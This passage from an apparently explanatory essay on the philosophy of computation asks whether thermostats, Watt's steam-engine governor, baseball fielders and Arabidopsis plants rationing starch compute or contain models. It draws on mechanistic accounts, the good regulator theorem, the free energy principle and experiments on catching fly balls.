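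Maley replies that the official definition doesn't mention conversion, and that adding it comes close to requiring representations, which the account is meant to avoid. Without that addition, one can argue that the strip computes. Whether the contact closes depends on the position of the strip's end and how hard it pulls, not on its colour, and a capsule of expanding wax could move the end in the same way. An opponent can answer that this makes the device like a corkscrew, since every version must respond to heat and move a contact.

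Coelho Mollo thinks simple thermostats shouldn't count as computing systems, and he worries that a loose reading of Piccinini's definition would include them. If having the function of turning one physical quantity into another in a regular way were enough for computing, thermometers and cell membranes would compute too. But if we tie each computing function to a particular quantity, such as voltage, an electronic computer and a hydraulic one can never perform the same computation.

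Coelho Mollo's solution for manufactured devices is to look at what their designers intended. Someone who designs a computer starts from a plan in terms of logic gates and memory, then chooses materials that will carry it out. This describes the chip well. If the metal strip's designer started from the way brass and steel expand, there was no medium-independent plan, so by this test the strip does not have the function of computing. But an engineer might first draw a diagram with boxes marked "compare with the limits" and "remember the last state", and then choose a metal strip because it is cheap. That strip may well have the function of computing by the same test, even if it is identical to the first.

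### Whether functions are objective

Some philosophers doubt that anything has a purpose independently of us. Carl Craver argues that the world contains causes, and that we assign functions to parts when this helps us explain something. Joe Dewhurst's version of the mechanistic account builds on this idea. In his version, a mechanism has the function of computing only where saying so helps to explain some phenomenon. The claim that the metal-strip thermostat compares two temperatures might be useful to a lecturer on control systems, but an electrician repairing the thermostat does not need it.

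Coelho Mollo thinks that this view is unstable. If functions are only a convenience and the explanation rests entirely on causes, the view becomes the causal account and can't explain miscomputation. If our explanations pick out functions that are really there, it becomes the account it was meant to replace. And if it makes computing itself depend on observers, the computational theory of mind becomes circular, as Campbell and Yang also warned. He also argues that biologists rely on functions so successfully that the sceptic has the burden of proof. But he admits that the mechanistic account is vulnerable here, because it depends on some objective theory of functions succeeding.

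In the comments below The Brains Blog's post *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini also concedes that some purposiveness "may even be in the eye of the beholder", and says this isn't necessarily bad.

The objection has less force for thermostats than for brains, because what a designer intended is an ordinary fact. But only the intentions of the people who designed the chip give it the function of subtracting. Nearly everyone who buys a thermostat wants a warm room, and many couldn't say which kind they have, so their wishes give both kinds only the function of controlling a heater.

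### Locks, gears and the place of the line

Maley accepts that some mechanisms have functions, but he objects that far too many of them pass the test. His main example is a cylinder lock. The input is the pattern of heights along the key, the internal state is the position of the pins, and the output is locked or unlocked. Only the heights matter, provided the key is rigid enough, and the lock's function is to respond to them. So the lock computes according to the test, and Maley thinks the same holds for torque wrenches, lawn sprinklers and bicycle gear shifters. By this reasoning the metal strip computes too.

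The alternative is to start from rules that are medium-independent by definition, such as the truth table for AND, and say that only devices that follow them compute. This works for machines that people design as computers. But a brain's rules aren't given by definition, so Maley concludes that on this reading natural systems could never compute.

Anderson and Piccinini's later posts on The Brains Blog contain a possible reply. They describe computations as methods for solving mathematical problems by operating on variables. Such a method is medium-independent, although any device that carries it out depends on its own materials. A locksmith isn't trying to solve a mathematical problem, so this description seems to exclude the lock. It includes the chip's subtractor, even though the people who use the thermostat have no interest in the answer, 51. For brains, Anderson and Piccinini appeal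 to the rate and timing of the electrical spikes that neurons send, which other materials could reproduce. Maley had already objected to an earlier version of this argument because people can make corkscrews from different materials too.

The philosopher Zoe Drayson raised a further problem in the comments. If the things a computer processes are abstract, they can't be parts of a mechanism, and if they are concrete, they can't be independent of their medium. Piccinini answered that they are aspects of a concrete device, and that other devices can share those aspects. The chip's pattern of high and low voltages for 1949 is a physical feature of the chip, and a row of beer tins and gaps could have the same pattern.

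Marcin Miłkowski, who also defends a mechanistic account, doubts that medium independence excludes much. On The Brains Blog he describes an explosion of hydrogen and oxygen entirely by the ways the molecules can move, a kind of description supposed to be special to computation. Anderson and Piccinini reply that they claim medium independence for computations, not for chemical reactions. This is consistent, but it means we need some other way to recognise a computation before we can apply the idea.

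Maley gives the example of a differential gear, which lets a car's wheels on opposite sides turn at different speeds in a bend, and which also did arithmetic in old mechanical computers. Maley says the gear computes only in the second case, because only there does its rotation represent a number. Coelho Mollo could reach the same verdict from the designers' plans, since the car's designer wanted the gear to help with cornering and the computer's designer wanted it to add numbers. On either account, someone who examined only the gear couldn't tell whether it was computing.

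### Opening the case

If both thermostats were in identical cases, a record of room temperatures and heater switching couldn't distinguish them, but other tests could. A strong magnet held against the case would disturb the metal strip but probably not the chip. Someone who opened the digital device could change the stored 50 and see both switching temperatures move by the same amount in opposite directions.

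These tests would show that the metal strip doesn't carry out the chip's procedure, because it has no separate state for the target or for the difference. The robust mapping account, which Anderson and Piccinini call essentially mechanistic, requires a physical state for each value, so the strip doesn't meet that requirement for the subtraction either.

The strip could still carry out the switching rule in some other way. Anderson and Piccinini point out that an analog computer can integrate in a single basic operation, while a digital one needs an algorithm made up of operations such as AND, OR and NOT. Someone who thinks the strip computes could similarly say that it compares temperatures in one step, without subtracting. Whether that is a computation depends on whether comparing is the strip's function or only our description of how it bends, and further measurements of the strip won't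 settle that.

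## A steam-engine governor

The metal-strip thermostat can only turn its heater on or off. The centrifugal governor that James Watt designed for steam engines adjusts the flow of steam continuously, and philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether it computes anything.

### How the governor works

A steam engine turns a heavy *flywheel*, which drives the factory's machines. Gears make a vertical spindle turn along with the flywheel. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end, and swing outwards and upwards as the spindle speeds up. The rising arms move a collar on the spindle, and a beam connects the collar to the valve that lets steam into the engine. The valve lets in less steam as the arms rise, which slows the engine, and more as they fall.

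To find the angle of the arms at a steady speed, we need the forces on one ball. Let m be its mass, l the length of the arm, θ the arm's angle from the vertical, and ω the spindle's speed in radians per second (a full turn is about 6.28 radians). The ball travels round a circle of radius l sin θ, which takes an inward force of mω²l sin θ. If we ignore the small pull of the collar, the arm supplies this force and also holds the ball up against gravity. Calling the arm's pull F, we get

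F sin θ = mω²l sin θ

F cos θ = mg

The first equation gives F = mω²l, and putting that into the second gives

cos θ = g/(ω²l)

For an arm 0.3 m long and a spindle turning at 8 radians per second, or about 76 turns a minute, cos θ = 9.81/(64 × 0.3) ≈ 0.511, so the arms settle at about 59 degrees. Other speeds give other angles:

| Spindle speed (radians per second) | Angle of the arms |
|---|---|
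| 5.7 or less | 0° (hanging straight down) |
| 6 | 25° |
| 7 | 48° |
| 8 | 59° |
| 9 | 66° |

The formula for θ contains a square, a division and an inverse cosine, but no part of the governor holds ω² as an intermediate value. The arms stop at 59 degrees because the forces on the balls balance there.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, add an equation for the engine. If the spindle and the flywheel turn at the same speed, it is

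I × dω/dt = k cos θ − G

Here I measures how hard it is to change the flywheel's speed, G is the load from the factory's machines, and k relates the height of the arms to the turning force of the steam. The speed is steady when k cos θ = G, so a heavier load requires lower arms. Suppose the load rises by 10 per cent while the engine is running at 8 radians per second. Then cos θ must rise from 0.511 to 0.562, which puts the arms at 56 degrees. By the first formula, they stay there only if the spindle turns at about 7.6 radians per second. So with the governor, the engine slows by about 5 per cent. With the valve stuck in one position, the engine in this model would slow until it stopped.

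### Van Gelder's two governors

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder asked how someone might control the same engine with a computer. The device would go through a cycle of steps:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the target speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve and go back to the first step.

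This computational governor needs symbols for the speed, the target and the pressure, and it processes them in sequence. Watt's governor has no such symbols, and its arms and the engine respond to each other at the same time. Van Gelder thought we understand this better through *dynamical systems theory*, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time, which often uses differential equations like the one for the engine.

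Van Gelder offered the governor as an alternative to the Turing machine for picturing how minds might work. He didn't claim that the governor has a mind. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he put the general claim as "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and defended it as an open empirical hypothesis.

The comparison shows that an engine can run steadily without anyone or anything carrying out the four steps. It is weaker evidence that Watt's governor doesn't compute, because analog computers don't take steps either. The pen of Kelvin's tide machine moves while the wheels are turning, and the machine still adds cosines. Isaac similarly argues in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation* that opponents of computational theories of mind have relied too heavily on intuitions about simple systems like the governor, and he recommends that they think about analog computers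 instead. His example is the MONIAC, which used flowing water to model an economy.

### Does the angle of the arms represent the speed?

William Bechtel replied to van Gelder in 1998 that Watt's governor does contain a representation. The angle of the arms depends on the engine's speed, and the valve responds to the angle, so the angle is a "stand-in" for the speed. One could check this by lifting the arms by hand while the engine runs at the right speed. The valve would close, as it does when the engine runs too fast.

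Van Gelder's argument already contained an answer, which is that angle and speed match only when the system has settled. If the spindle jumps from 8 to 9 radians per second, the arms are at first still at 59 degrees. They take about a fifth of a second to reach 66, and without much friction they will swing past it. Anyone who used the table to read the speed from the angle during that time would get the wrong speed. But a thermometer also lags behind a sudden change in temperature, and we don't usually conclude that its reading no longer represents the temperature. So the angle still seems to represent the speed, though imperfectly.

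Van Gelder also doubted that talk of representation explains anything that the equations leave out. I think Bechtel has the better case here. An engineer who wants to replace the arms with an electronic sensor needs to know that their job is to pass on the engine's speed, and the equations alone don't distinguish this from everything else the arms do. In *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a psychologist who had long liked van Gelder's argument admitted that Bechtel might have won them over on one point.

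*Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) argues that much of the resistance to Bechtel's view arises because the governor's parts act on one another by force. We think of a representation as something another part reads, but the arms simply push the valve. Suppose an engineer replaces the beam with a sensor that reads the arms' angle and an electric motor that moves the valve. The valve still opens and closes as before, although the arms no longer push it. If the angle represents the engine's speed in the altered governor, it is hard to see why it wouldn't in the original.

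Still, Bechtel's reply doesn't show that the governor computes. The height of the mercury in a thermometer represents the temperature, but few people would call a thermometer a computer. Even the semantic account requires a computer to process its representations, and the only thing in Watt's governor that might count as processing is the link from the angle to the valve.

### Must a good controller be a model?

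The cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made a more general argument in a 1970 paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If that claim is true, and the governor is a good regulator, then it must be a model of the engine, whatever we think about the angle of its arms.

They proved something weaker than the title. Suppose that an attendant controls an engine by choosing one of four valve settings, and that these settings give the right speed:

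| Load | Settings that give the right speed |
|---|---|
| Light | 1 |
| Medium | 2 or 3 |
| Heavy | 4 |

An attendant who always chooses 2 for a medium load has exactly one response to each load. This mapping from loads to responses makes the responses a model of the load in Conant and Ashby's sense. Another attendant might toss a coin to choose between 2 and 3 for the same load and control the engine equally well, but the load would no longer determine the response, so there would be no such mapping. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem covers only regulators that aren't "unnecessarily complex", which excludes the attendant who tosses a coin.

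The first attendant doesn't have much of a model either. A list of three responses satisfies the theorem but contains no prediction of what the engine will do next. Watt's governor comes close to having such a list, because in steady running each load corresponds to one angle of the arms.

Control engineers have a related result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels a certain kind of disturbance, and keeps doing so when the engine's properties drift a little, must contain a part that can produce the same kind of signal as the disturbance. For a load that changes once and then stays constant, that part is an *integrator*, which adds up the error over time and holds its total when the error is zero.

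Watt's governor has no integrator, which is why the heavier load left the engine at 7.6 instead of 8. An engineer could add one in the form of a motor that keeps opening the valve as long as the engine is too slow. The motor would stop only when the speed was back at 8, with the valve open just far enough for the extra load. So the principle does imply something about what a controller must contain to remove the error completely, but the "model" it requires here is only a part that can hold a constant value. The motor works without any record of the flywheel's weight or of how steam drives a piston.

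### A dispute about the word "model"

In an online dispute about thermostats and the cruise controls in cars, one side argued that such devices contain no models at all. By a model they meant a set of signals inside the device that relate to one another as the corresponding things outside do. A simple cruise control follows the rule

throttle = constant × (target speed − measured speed)

and none of its signals corresponds to a hill or a headwind. The designer has to know that opening the throttle makes the car go faster, but the device doesn't contain this knowledge. Similarly, if someone fitted the governor's beam backwards, so that rising arms opened the valve, the engine would race and nothing in the governor would register a mistake.

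Their opponents had two main replies. One was that a controller has a model of its surroundings if someone who knows the controller's state can describe the surroundings more briefly. A thermostat passes this test because its sensor reveals the room's temperature. But a thermometer also passes it and controls nothing, so this kind of information can't explain the control.

The other reply was mathematical. For some control problems, a simple rule like the cruise control's is the best possible one. A controller that explicitly weighed probabilities could do no better, so one might say that the simple controller implicitly has the same model. But a single rule can be the best one for several problems with different goals and disturbances, so we can work out a model from the rule only after assuming which problem the controller is solving.

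Virgo and colleagues build this dependence on an observer into a new theorem. It applies even to needlessly complex regulators, but only to deterministic ones. It would therefore cover an attendant who alternated between settings 2 and 3 for a medium load, but not the one who tosses a coin. In the theorem, the regulator and its surroundings are a pair of machines that change state in steps, and an observer decides which combined states count as good. The regulator succeeds if there is a *regulating set*, a collection of good combined states that the pair never leaves once inside.

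A much simplified governor shows how this works. The arms are either up or down. While they are down, the engine's speed rises by 1 at each step, and while they are up, it falls by 1. The arms then go up if the new speed is 8 or more, and down if it is 7 or less. An observer who wants a speed between 6 and 9 can choose a regulating set with four members: arms down at speed 6 or 7, and arms up at speed 8 or 9. The observer then treats the arms as if they carried a belief about the speed:

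| Arms now | "Belief" about the speed now | Possible speeds at the next step | If the arms are then down | If the arms are then up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 6 or 7 | 7 or 8 | It must be 7 | It must be 8 |
| Up | 8 or 9 | 7 or 8 | It must be 7 | It must be 8 |

A person reasoning about this engine would reach the conclusions in the last two columns. The "beliefs" for the arms' new position always include the right conclusion, but they are vaguer. "Down" goes with 6 or 7, while the person could have worked out that it was 7. Virgo and colleagues allow this vagueness as a kind of forgetting. They prove that such an interpretation exists whenever there is a regulating set, and that the "beliefs" always satisfy the goal the observer has chosen. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) makes a similar connection for the engineers' principle, but only for controllers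 that can observe the full state of what they control.

The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute to it the unchanging belief that the door is somewhere in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose state changes in complicated ways as the clues come in. The governor lies between the two. Virgo and colleagues also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. Their theorem guarantees only that a successful regulator can be interpreted in some such way, and whether an interpretation is worth adopting depends on how much of the regulator's behaviour it captures. Theorems about artificial agents that can reach many different goals concern a more demanding kind of model.

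### Rewriting the governor as inference

Baltieri and colleagues went further and described the governor as if it made statistical inferences. They used the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, which describes organisms and other lasting things as if they kept a quantity called *variational free energy* low. In simple cases this quantity is a weighted sum of squared prediction errors. In this framework, a system can lower it through perception, which means improving its estimates, or through action, which means changing what it senses.

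They began with a *generative model*, a set of assumptions about how hidden causes produce observations:

θ = x + z

dx/dt = −α(x − θ₀) + w

The "observation" is the angle of the arms, θ. It equals a hidden state of the engine, x, plus some noise, z. The hidden state returns to the equilibrium angle θ₀ at a rate set by α, apart from more noise, w. If μ is the best estimate of x and μ′ is the estimate of how fast x is changing, the free energy is, apart from a constant,

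F = ½[π_z(θ − μ)² + π_w(μ′ + α(μ − θ₀))²]

Each π is a *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of the noise, so errors in a less noisy quantity count for more. The derivation then has three steps:

1. Let μ change so as to reduce F. If α is very large, μ settles at θ₀ almost at once, so the "expected" angle is simply the equilibrium angle.
2. Let the action, a, change so as to reduce F. This gives da/dt = −(∂θ/∂a) × π_z × (θ − θ₀), where ∂θ/∂a is the effect of the action on the angle.
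3. Set π_z equal to k/I and ∂θ/∂a equal to sin θ₀.

The result is

da/dt = −sin θ₀ × (k/I) × (θ − θ₀)

If we read a as the engine's speed, the engine's own equation gives this result for small departures from equilibrium. We can therefore describe the engine and governor as an agent that expects its arms to be at 59 degrees and acts to bring them there.

The match is correct, but Baltieri and colleagues obtained it by choosing the constants in the third step to fit an equation they already had. Nobody measured any noise in the governor. Since π_z is k/I, a heavier flywheel makes the governor "less certain" of what it senses, which is an odd way to describe a mechanical device. Baltieri and colleagues also note that we could reverse the roles and treat the engine as an agent that acts to control its observations of the governor.

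They conclude that looking inside the governor for the generative model would be a "category mistake". The noise terms express an observer's uncertainty, and the large value of α is the observer's assumption. They compare this mistake to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron and then works out the force.

### The map and the territory

If we can redescribe a governor in this way, a similar description of a brain may not show that the brain makes inferences. Defenders and critics of the free energy principle disagree about how much of a problem this is.

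Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, separates the structure of a model from its *construal*, which is what scientists take the structure to be about. In 1910 Alfred Lotka wrote down equations for the concentrations of reacting chemicals. Vito Volterra used formally equivalent equations in 1926 to explain why predatory fish had flourished in the Adriatic during the First World War, when fishing almost stopped. The structure alone doesn't determine whether the model is about chemicals or fish. Andrews argues that the free energy principle is likewise only a structure, so it is a mistake to ask whether it is true. The question does make sense for a model built from the principle, with a construal for a particular system. Andrews also warns against *reification*, which is mistaking a feature of the mathematics for a feature of the world. Variational free energy, for example, is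 a statistical quantity, although it shares its name and form with a physical energy.

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston et al., 2022) accepts part of this. It calls the principle almost tautological and says that it isn't a falsifiable theory of how things behave. It compares the principle with that of least action in physics, which isn't a guide to throwing a ball but can be used to simulate the ball's path. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it means that a system's fit to the principle can't be evidence that the system infers anything, because it would fit either way.

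Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reject the charge that they confuse a map with the territory. They regard the principle as a model of how physical systems can themselves be seen as modelling their surroundings, so they think talk of models belongs in it. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) describes the principle, metaphorically, as a map of every possible map "of, or held by, a physical system". This description covers both a map of the governor, which Baltieri and colleagues certainly have, and a map held by the governor. The main dispute is over whether the governor holds one.

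In a commentary on Michael Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Friston says that a system's internal dynamics look "as if" they infer the causes of sensory data. He adds that at a suitable scale we can give an exact description of neural activity as inference, just as astronomers can describe the Moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere. Kirchhoff replies in *Response to Karl Friston* that such a description is exact only under idealised conditions, which he doesn't regard as a defect. He compares it with Galileo's law that a ball rolling down one side of a bowl rises to the same height on the other, which holds only without friction or air resistance. A commenter on his post objects that leaving out friction only removes a physical property, while calling neural activity "inference" adds meaning that wasn't in the physics. The objection seems right about the governor. Whether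 it is right about brains depends on whether their states already have meaning, and we can't determine that from the idealisation or its exactness.

In her book *A Drive to Survive*, the philosopher Kathryn Nave argues that the free energy principle falls short as an explanation of life and intelligence (Brain Inspired, *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*). She favours an account based on *closure of constraints*, in which the parts of an organism maintain one another. A governor's parts don't do this, since someone has to replace its worn hinges. Nave's account may explain why organisms have goals of their own and governors don't, but an electronic calculator computes even though it can't repair itself, so closure can't be what makes something compute.

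Inference can be tested more directly. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes *being* a model, as an observer might say of the governor, from *having* one. It holds that we are justified in saying a system has a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions. In the rewritten equations, the response to an error depends on how noisy the observations are. If the governor estimated that noise, it would respond less strongly to each degree of error when worn gears shook its arms. But the beam moves the valve by the same amount for each degree, however much the arms shake. We could say that the governor has a fixed belief about the noise, but the description would then predict nothing that the beam and the flywheel don't already explain.

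## A fielder catching a ball and a plant rationing starch

A physicist works out where a ball will land by solving differential equations like the one for the steam engine's speed. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that a man who catches a high ball behaves as if he had solved such equations to predict its path. The economist Milton Friedman had already said something similar about an expert billiard player. But Dawkins also claimed that something equivalent to the calculation actually happens below the level of consciousness.

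We can't list everything that changes inside a catcher the way we did for the thermostats. But experimenters can change how the ball flies and see whether the catcher moves as the calculation predicts.

### Calculating the landing point

Suppose a baseball leaves the bat with a horizontal speed v and an upward speed u. If we ignore air resistance, its height after t seconds is

y = ut − ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The ball returns to its starting height after T = 2u/g seconds, and by then it has travelled a distance vT. With v = 20 and u = 19.62 metres per second, it lands after 4 seconds, 80 metres away.

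An outfielder could in principle calculate where the ball will land and run there. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* attributes to Saxberg the hypothesis that fielders perceive the ball's initial speed and direction and feed them into an internal simulation of its flight. This would be difficult, because the ball is a speck to a distant fielder when it leaves the bat, and it then slows down in the air and swerves if it spins.

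### A rule without a landing point

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman published a simpler method. Let α be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball, and suppose that the fielder is already standing at the landing point. The ball's horizontal distance from the fielder is v(T − t). Since u = gT/2, we can write its height as ½gt(T − t). Dividing the height by the distance gives

tan α = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt/(2v)

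So tan α grows at a constant rate, which for our ball is 9.81/40, or about 0.245 a second. Fielders standing elsewhere see something different:

| Time | Tan α at 70 m (ball lands behind) | Tan α at 80 m (landing point) | Tan α at 90 m (ball lands in front) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 seconds | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 3 seconds | 1.47 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

For a fielder at 70 metres, tan α grows faster and faster, and for one at 90 metres its growth slows down. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* describes Chapman's strategy with the same three cases, in which the ball flies over the fielder, reaches the fielder or falls short. The fielder can therefore run back when the growth of tan α speeds up and forward when it slows down. Psychologists call this strategy *optical acceleration cancellation*.

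The rule also works for a fielder who starts in the wrong place. If a running fielder manages to keep tan α growing at some constant rate c, then at every moment the distance to the ball is

y/(ct) = g(T − t)/(2c)

which shrinks to zero exactly when the ball lands. The fielder needn't know g, v, T or the landing point, and c can have any value as long as it stays the same. Like the cruise control, which has no signal for hills, the fielder only has to correct an error. This also helps with wind and air resistance, because the fielder keeps correcting for whatever the ball does.

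It is hard to tell from ordinary catches which method a fielder uses. Suppose the fielder at 90 metres calculates the landing point and runs there at a steady 2.5 metres per second, arriving at the same time as the ball. By the same algebra, tan α will grow at a constant 0.218 a second, so a fielder who cancels instead of calculating would take the same path at the same speed.

### Keeping the ball on a straight line

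McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, doubted Chapman's rule because people are poor at judging acceleration. They also noted that outfielders find a ball hit straight at them harder to catch than one hit to the side, even though there seems to be less to keep track of.

In their *linear optical trajectory* theory, fielders watch the shape of the ball's path across their view. Let β be the sideways angle between the ball and home plate, where the batter stands. If the fielder runs so that tan α/tan β stays constant, the ball appears to climb in a straight line from home plate. If the line starts to curve towards the ground, the fielder is too far back. People notice curves much more easily than accelerations. A ball hit straight at the fielder has no sideways movement to use.

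In McBeath and colleagues' first experiment, a camera on a tower filmed two students catching balls launched from about 50 metres away. In 28 catches, 71 per cent of the running paths curved significantly and 75 per cent varied in speed, as the theory predicts. Only 3 per cent showed the constant speed that they expected from acceleration cancelling. In the second experiment, two students each carried a camera on the shoulder. Over 27 catches, a straight line accounted for a median of 96 per cent of the variation in the ball's path across the camera's view.

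This is a close fit, but Chapman's rule predicts that tan α will change in a straight line over time, and a straight line also accounted for a median of more than 99 per cent of its variation. The curved paths count against Chapman's rule only if we also assume that fielders stay in line with the ball. McLeod, Reed and Dienes drop that assumption. In their version, the fielder cancels the acceleration and separately controls how fast the head and eyes turn sideways to follow the ball. They report that a simulated fielder following these two rules takes a path indistinguishable from those of real fielders.

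McBeath and colleagues also argue that their theory explains why fielders run into walls while chasing balls they can't catch. A fielder who follows the rule knows that the catch is under control but not when it will happen. Chapman's rule would explain the collisions equally well. The collisions are evidence against the idea that fielders calculate the landing point, since a fielder who had done so could tell that it lies beyond the wall.

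### Impossible flights

*Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (Fink, Foo and Warren, 2009) tested the theories with virtual balls whose vertical motion could be altered in mid-flight, producing paths that no batted ball could follow. Eight baseball and four softball players from university teams wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a space about 12 metres square (Brown University, 2010).

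A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose gravity halves when our ball reaches the top of its flight, after 2 seconds. The ball then stays up longer and lands about 97 metres from the bat instead of 80. A fielder who calculated the landing point at the start will wait at 80 metres while the ball flies overhead. A fielder at the same spot who cancels acceleration will see tan α reach 0.86 instead of 0.74 at 3 seconds into the flight, and start to run back. Someone who keeps the ball on a straight line may also have to change how fast they run sideways, because that rule ties tan α to tan β.

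The players moved as acceleration cancelling predicts, and their movement didn't fit either of the other theories. According to Brown University, William Warren, the senior researcher, concluded that fielders can catch the ball by tracking this one visual quantity, without working out where it will land. The experiment is good evidence that fielders don't just calculate the landing point once, when the ball leaves the bat. But a fielder who recalculated it throughout the flight would also have noticed the change and run back.

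Some fielders do seem to predict where the ball will land. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on a long fly ball, ran straight to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. He couldn't have been cancelling the ball's apparent acceleration while he wasn't watching it. Brown University treats this catch as an exception that may have involved luck. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball* reports that Chodosh and colleagues think it is typical. In their view, fielders look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait.

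How quickly fielders react doesn't decide between these views. McLeod and Dienes (1996) found that fielders were running in the right direction within 840 milliseconds in 74 per cent of catches. This doesn't require an early prediction, because a fielder can use Chapman's rule to choose between forward and back without knowing how far to go. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, conclude that people don't use optical acceleration to judge whether they can reach a ball. So even if the rule guides their running, fielders must use something else to decide whether to chase a ball.

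Mistakes can also help show which method a fielder uses, because methods that lead to the same catch may lead to different errors. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes experienced major-league players who misjudge balls hit almost straight up over the infield and lunge for them at the last instant. The path of such a ball can be far from a parabola, so a fielder who follows an optical rule may head for the wrong place until late in the flight. But a fielder who calculated the ball's path as a normal parabola would go wrong too.

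### Changing gravity

If fielders keep recalculating, they need a value for g, while Chapman's rule works without one. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, therefore varied gravity in virtual reality. Their model estimates how long the ball has left to fly. At launch, the formula is

time left = 2 × (ball's real size ÷ its visual angle) × (rate at which α grows) ÷ g

Dividing the ball's size by its visual angle, in radians, gives its distance. A football 0.22 metres across that fills 0.0055 radians is 40 metres away. If α is growing by 0.43 radians a second, the ball is rising at 0.43 × 40 = 17.2 metres per second, so it will be in the air for 2 × 17.2/9.81 ≈ 3.5 seconds. The simulated fielder estimates the landing point from this flight time, starts running, and repeats the estimate throughout the flight.

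The researchers analysed data from 11 participants. Each ball started 40 metres away and came down 3 metres from where the participant had been standing. Gravity was normal, 10 per cent stronger or 10 per cent weaker. The ball disappeared after 90 per cent of its flight, and participants pressed a button when they thought it had returned to eye level.

Someone who expects normal gravity will overestimate the time left when gravity is stronger, and so will expect the ball to travel farther than it does. When the ball was going to land in front of them, participants took a more curved path under stronger gravity, as the predictive model says they should. A simulated fielder who followed the rule of cancelling acceleration took a less curved one. The predictive model also fitted the participants' speeds slightly better, with an R² of 0.98 for movement towards or away from the ball, against 0.96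 for the rule. The predictive model had an extra adjustable number, but the rule still failed to reproduce the paths when Aguado and López-Moliner made it more flexible too.

That extra number was the weight participants gave to the Earth's gravity, and its best-fitting value was 0.192. So when gravity was 10 per cent stronger, they moved as if it were about 8 per cent stronger and overestimated the remaining time by roughly 2 per cent. They apparently picked up most of the change from what they saw.

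Aguado and López-Moliner say that when gravity doesn't change, as in Fink and colleagues' study, their model's predictions are almost indistinguishable from the rule's. This may reconcile the two results, but Aguado and López-Moliner used only balls that followed parabolas, so they didn't test the model on a flight that changed halfway.

Aguado and López-Moliner's experiment suggests that fielders are sensitive to gravity, which Chapman's rule leaves out. It is weaker evidence that the fielder's brain stores a value for g and divides by it. They allow that a combination of visual cues might guide the fielder without any stored value. The model also includes the ball's size, and if participants had assumed a standard football, they should have taken different paths for larger and smaller balls. Size hardly affected their paths, though it did affect when they pressed the button.

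Simple rules and prediction could also come from a single strategy. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a model by Belousov and colleagues that treats catching as a control problem with uncertain information. According to Aguado and López-Moliner, the model's simulated fielder switches between following the ball and predicting its flight, depending on how long the flight lasts and how uncertain the observations are.

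Even if Chapman's rule is right, the fielder may still be computing. Something in the fielder has to respond to changes in how fast tan α grows, and many philosophers would call that computing. The experiments can only show which quantities the fielder's movements depend on, and so which calculation is plausible.

### A plant that runs out of starch at dawn

*Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant that biologists often study, stores starch in its leaves by day and lives on it at night. It uses about 95 per cent of the starch by dawn. If the starch runs out earlier the plant starves, and if much is left over the plant has grown less than it could. Scialdone, Mugford and colleagues (2013), in *Arabidopsis plants perform arithmetic division to prevent starvation at night*, claim that the plant sets its rate of use by a division:

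rate = starch remaining ÷ time until expected dawn

If a plant has 100 units of starch and 12 hours until dawn, it uses 8.3 units an hour. After 6 hours it has 50 units left and 6 hours to go, so the rate is still 8.3. The amount therefore falls in a straight line, which is roughly what biologists observe. If the plant used a fixed percentage every hour instead, the amount would fall quickly at first and then level off.

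A plant that always used 8.3 units an hour would also produce the straight line in a normal night. To separate the two hypotheses, the researchers grew plants with 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness, then changed one day. In the following table the amounts of starch are invented, on the assumption that starch builds up steadily in the light:

| Change | Starch at dusk | Hours to expected dawn | Rate by division | What a fixed rate of 8.3 would do |
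|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 12 | 8.3 | Use it all by dawn |
| Darkness 8 hours after dawn | 67 | 16 | 4.2 | Run out 8 hours early |
| Darkness 16 hours after dawn | 133 | 8 | 16.7 | Leave half unused |
| Dimmer light, half the starch | 50 | 12 | 4.2 | Run out 6 hours early |

In every case the real plants used up nearly all their starch at about the expected dawn, and the amount fell in an approximately straight line. A distantly related grass, *Brachypodium distachyon*, adjusted to an early night in the same way.

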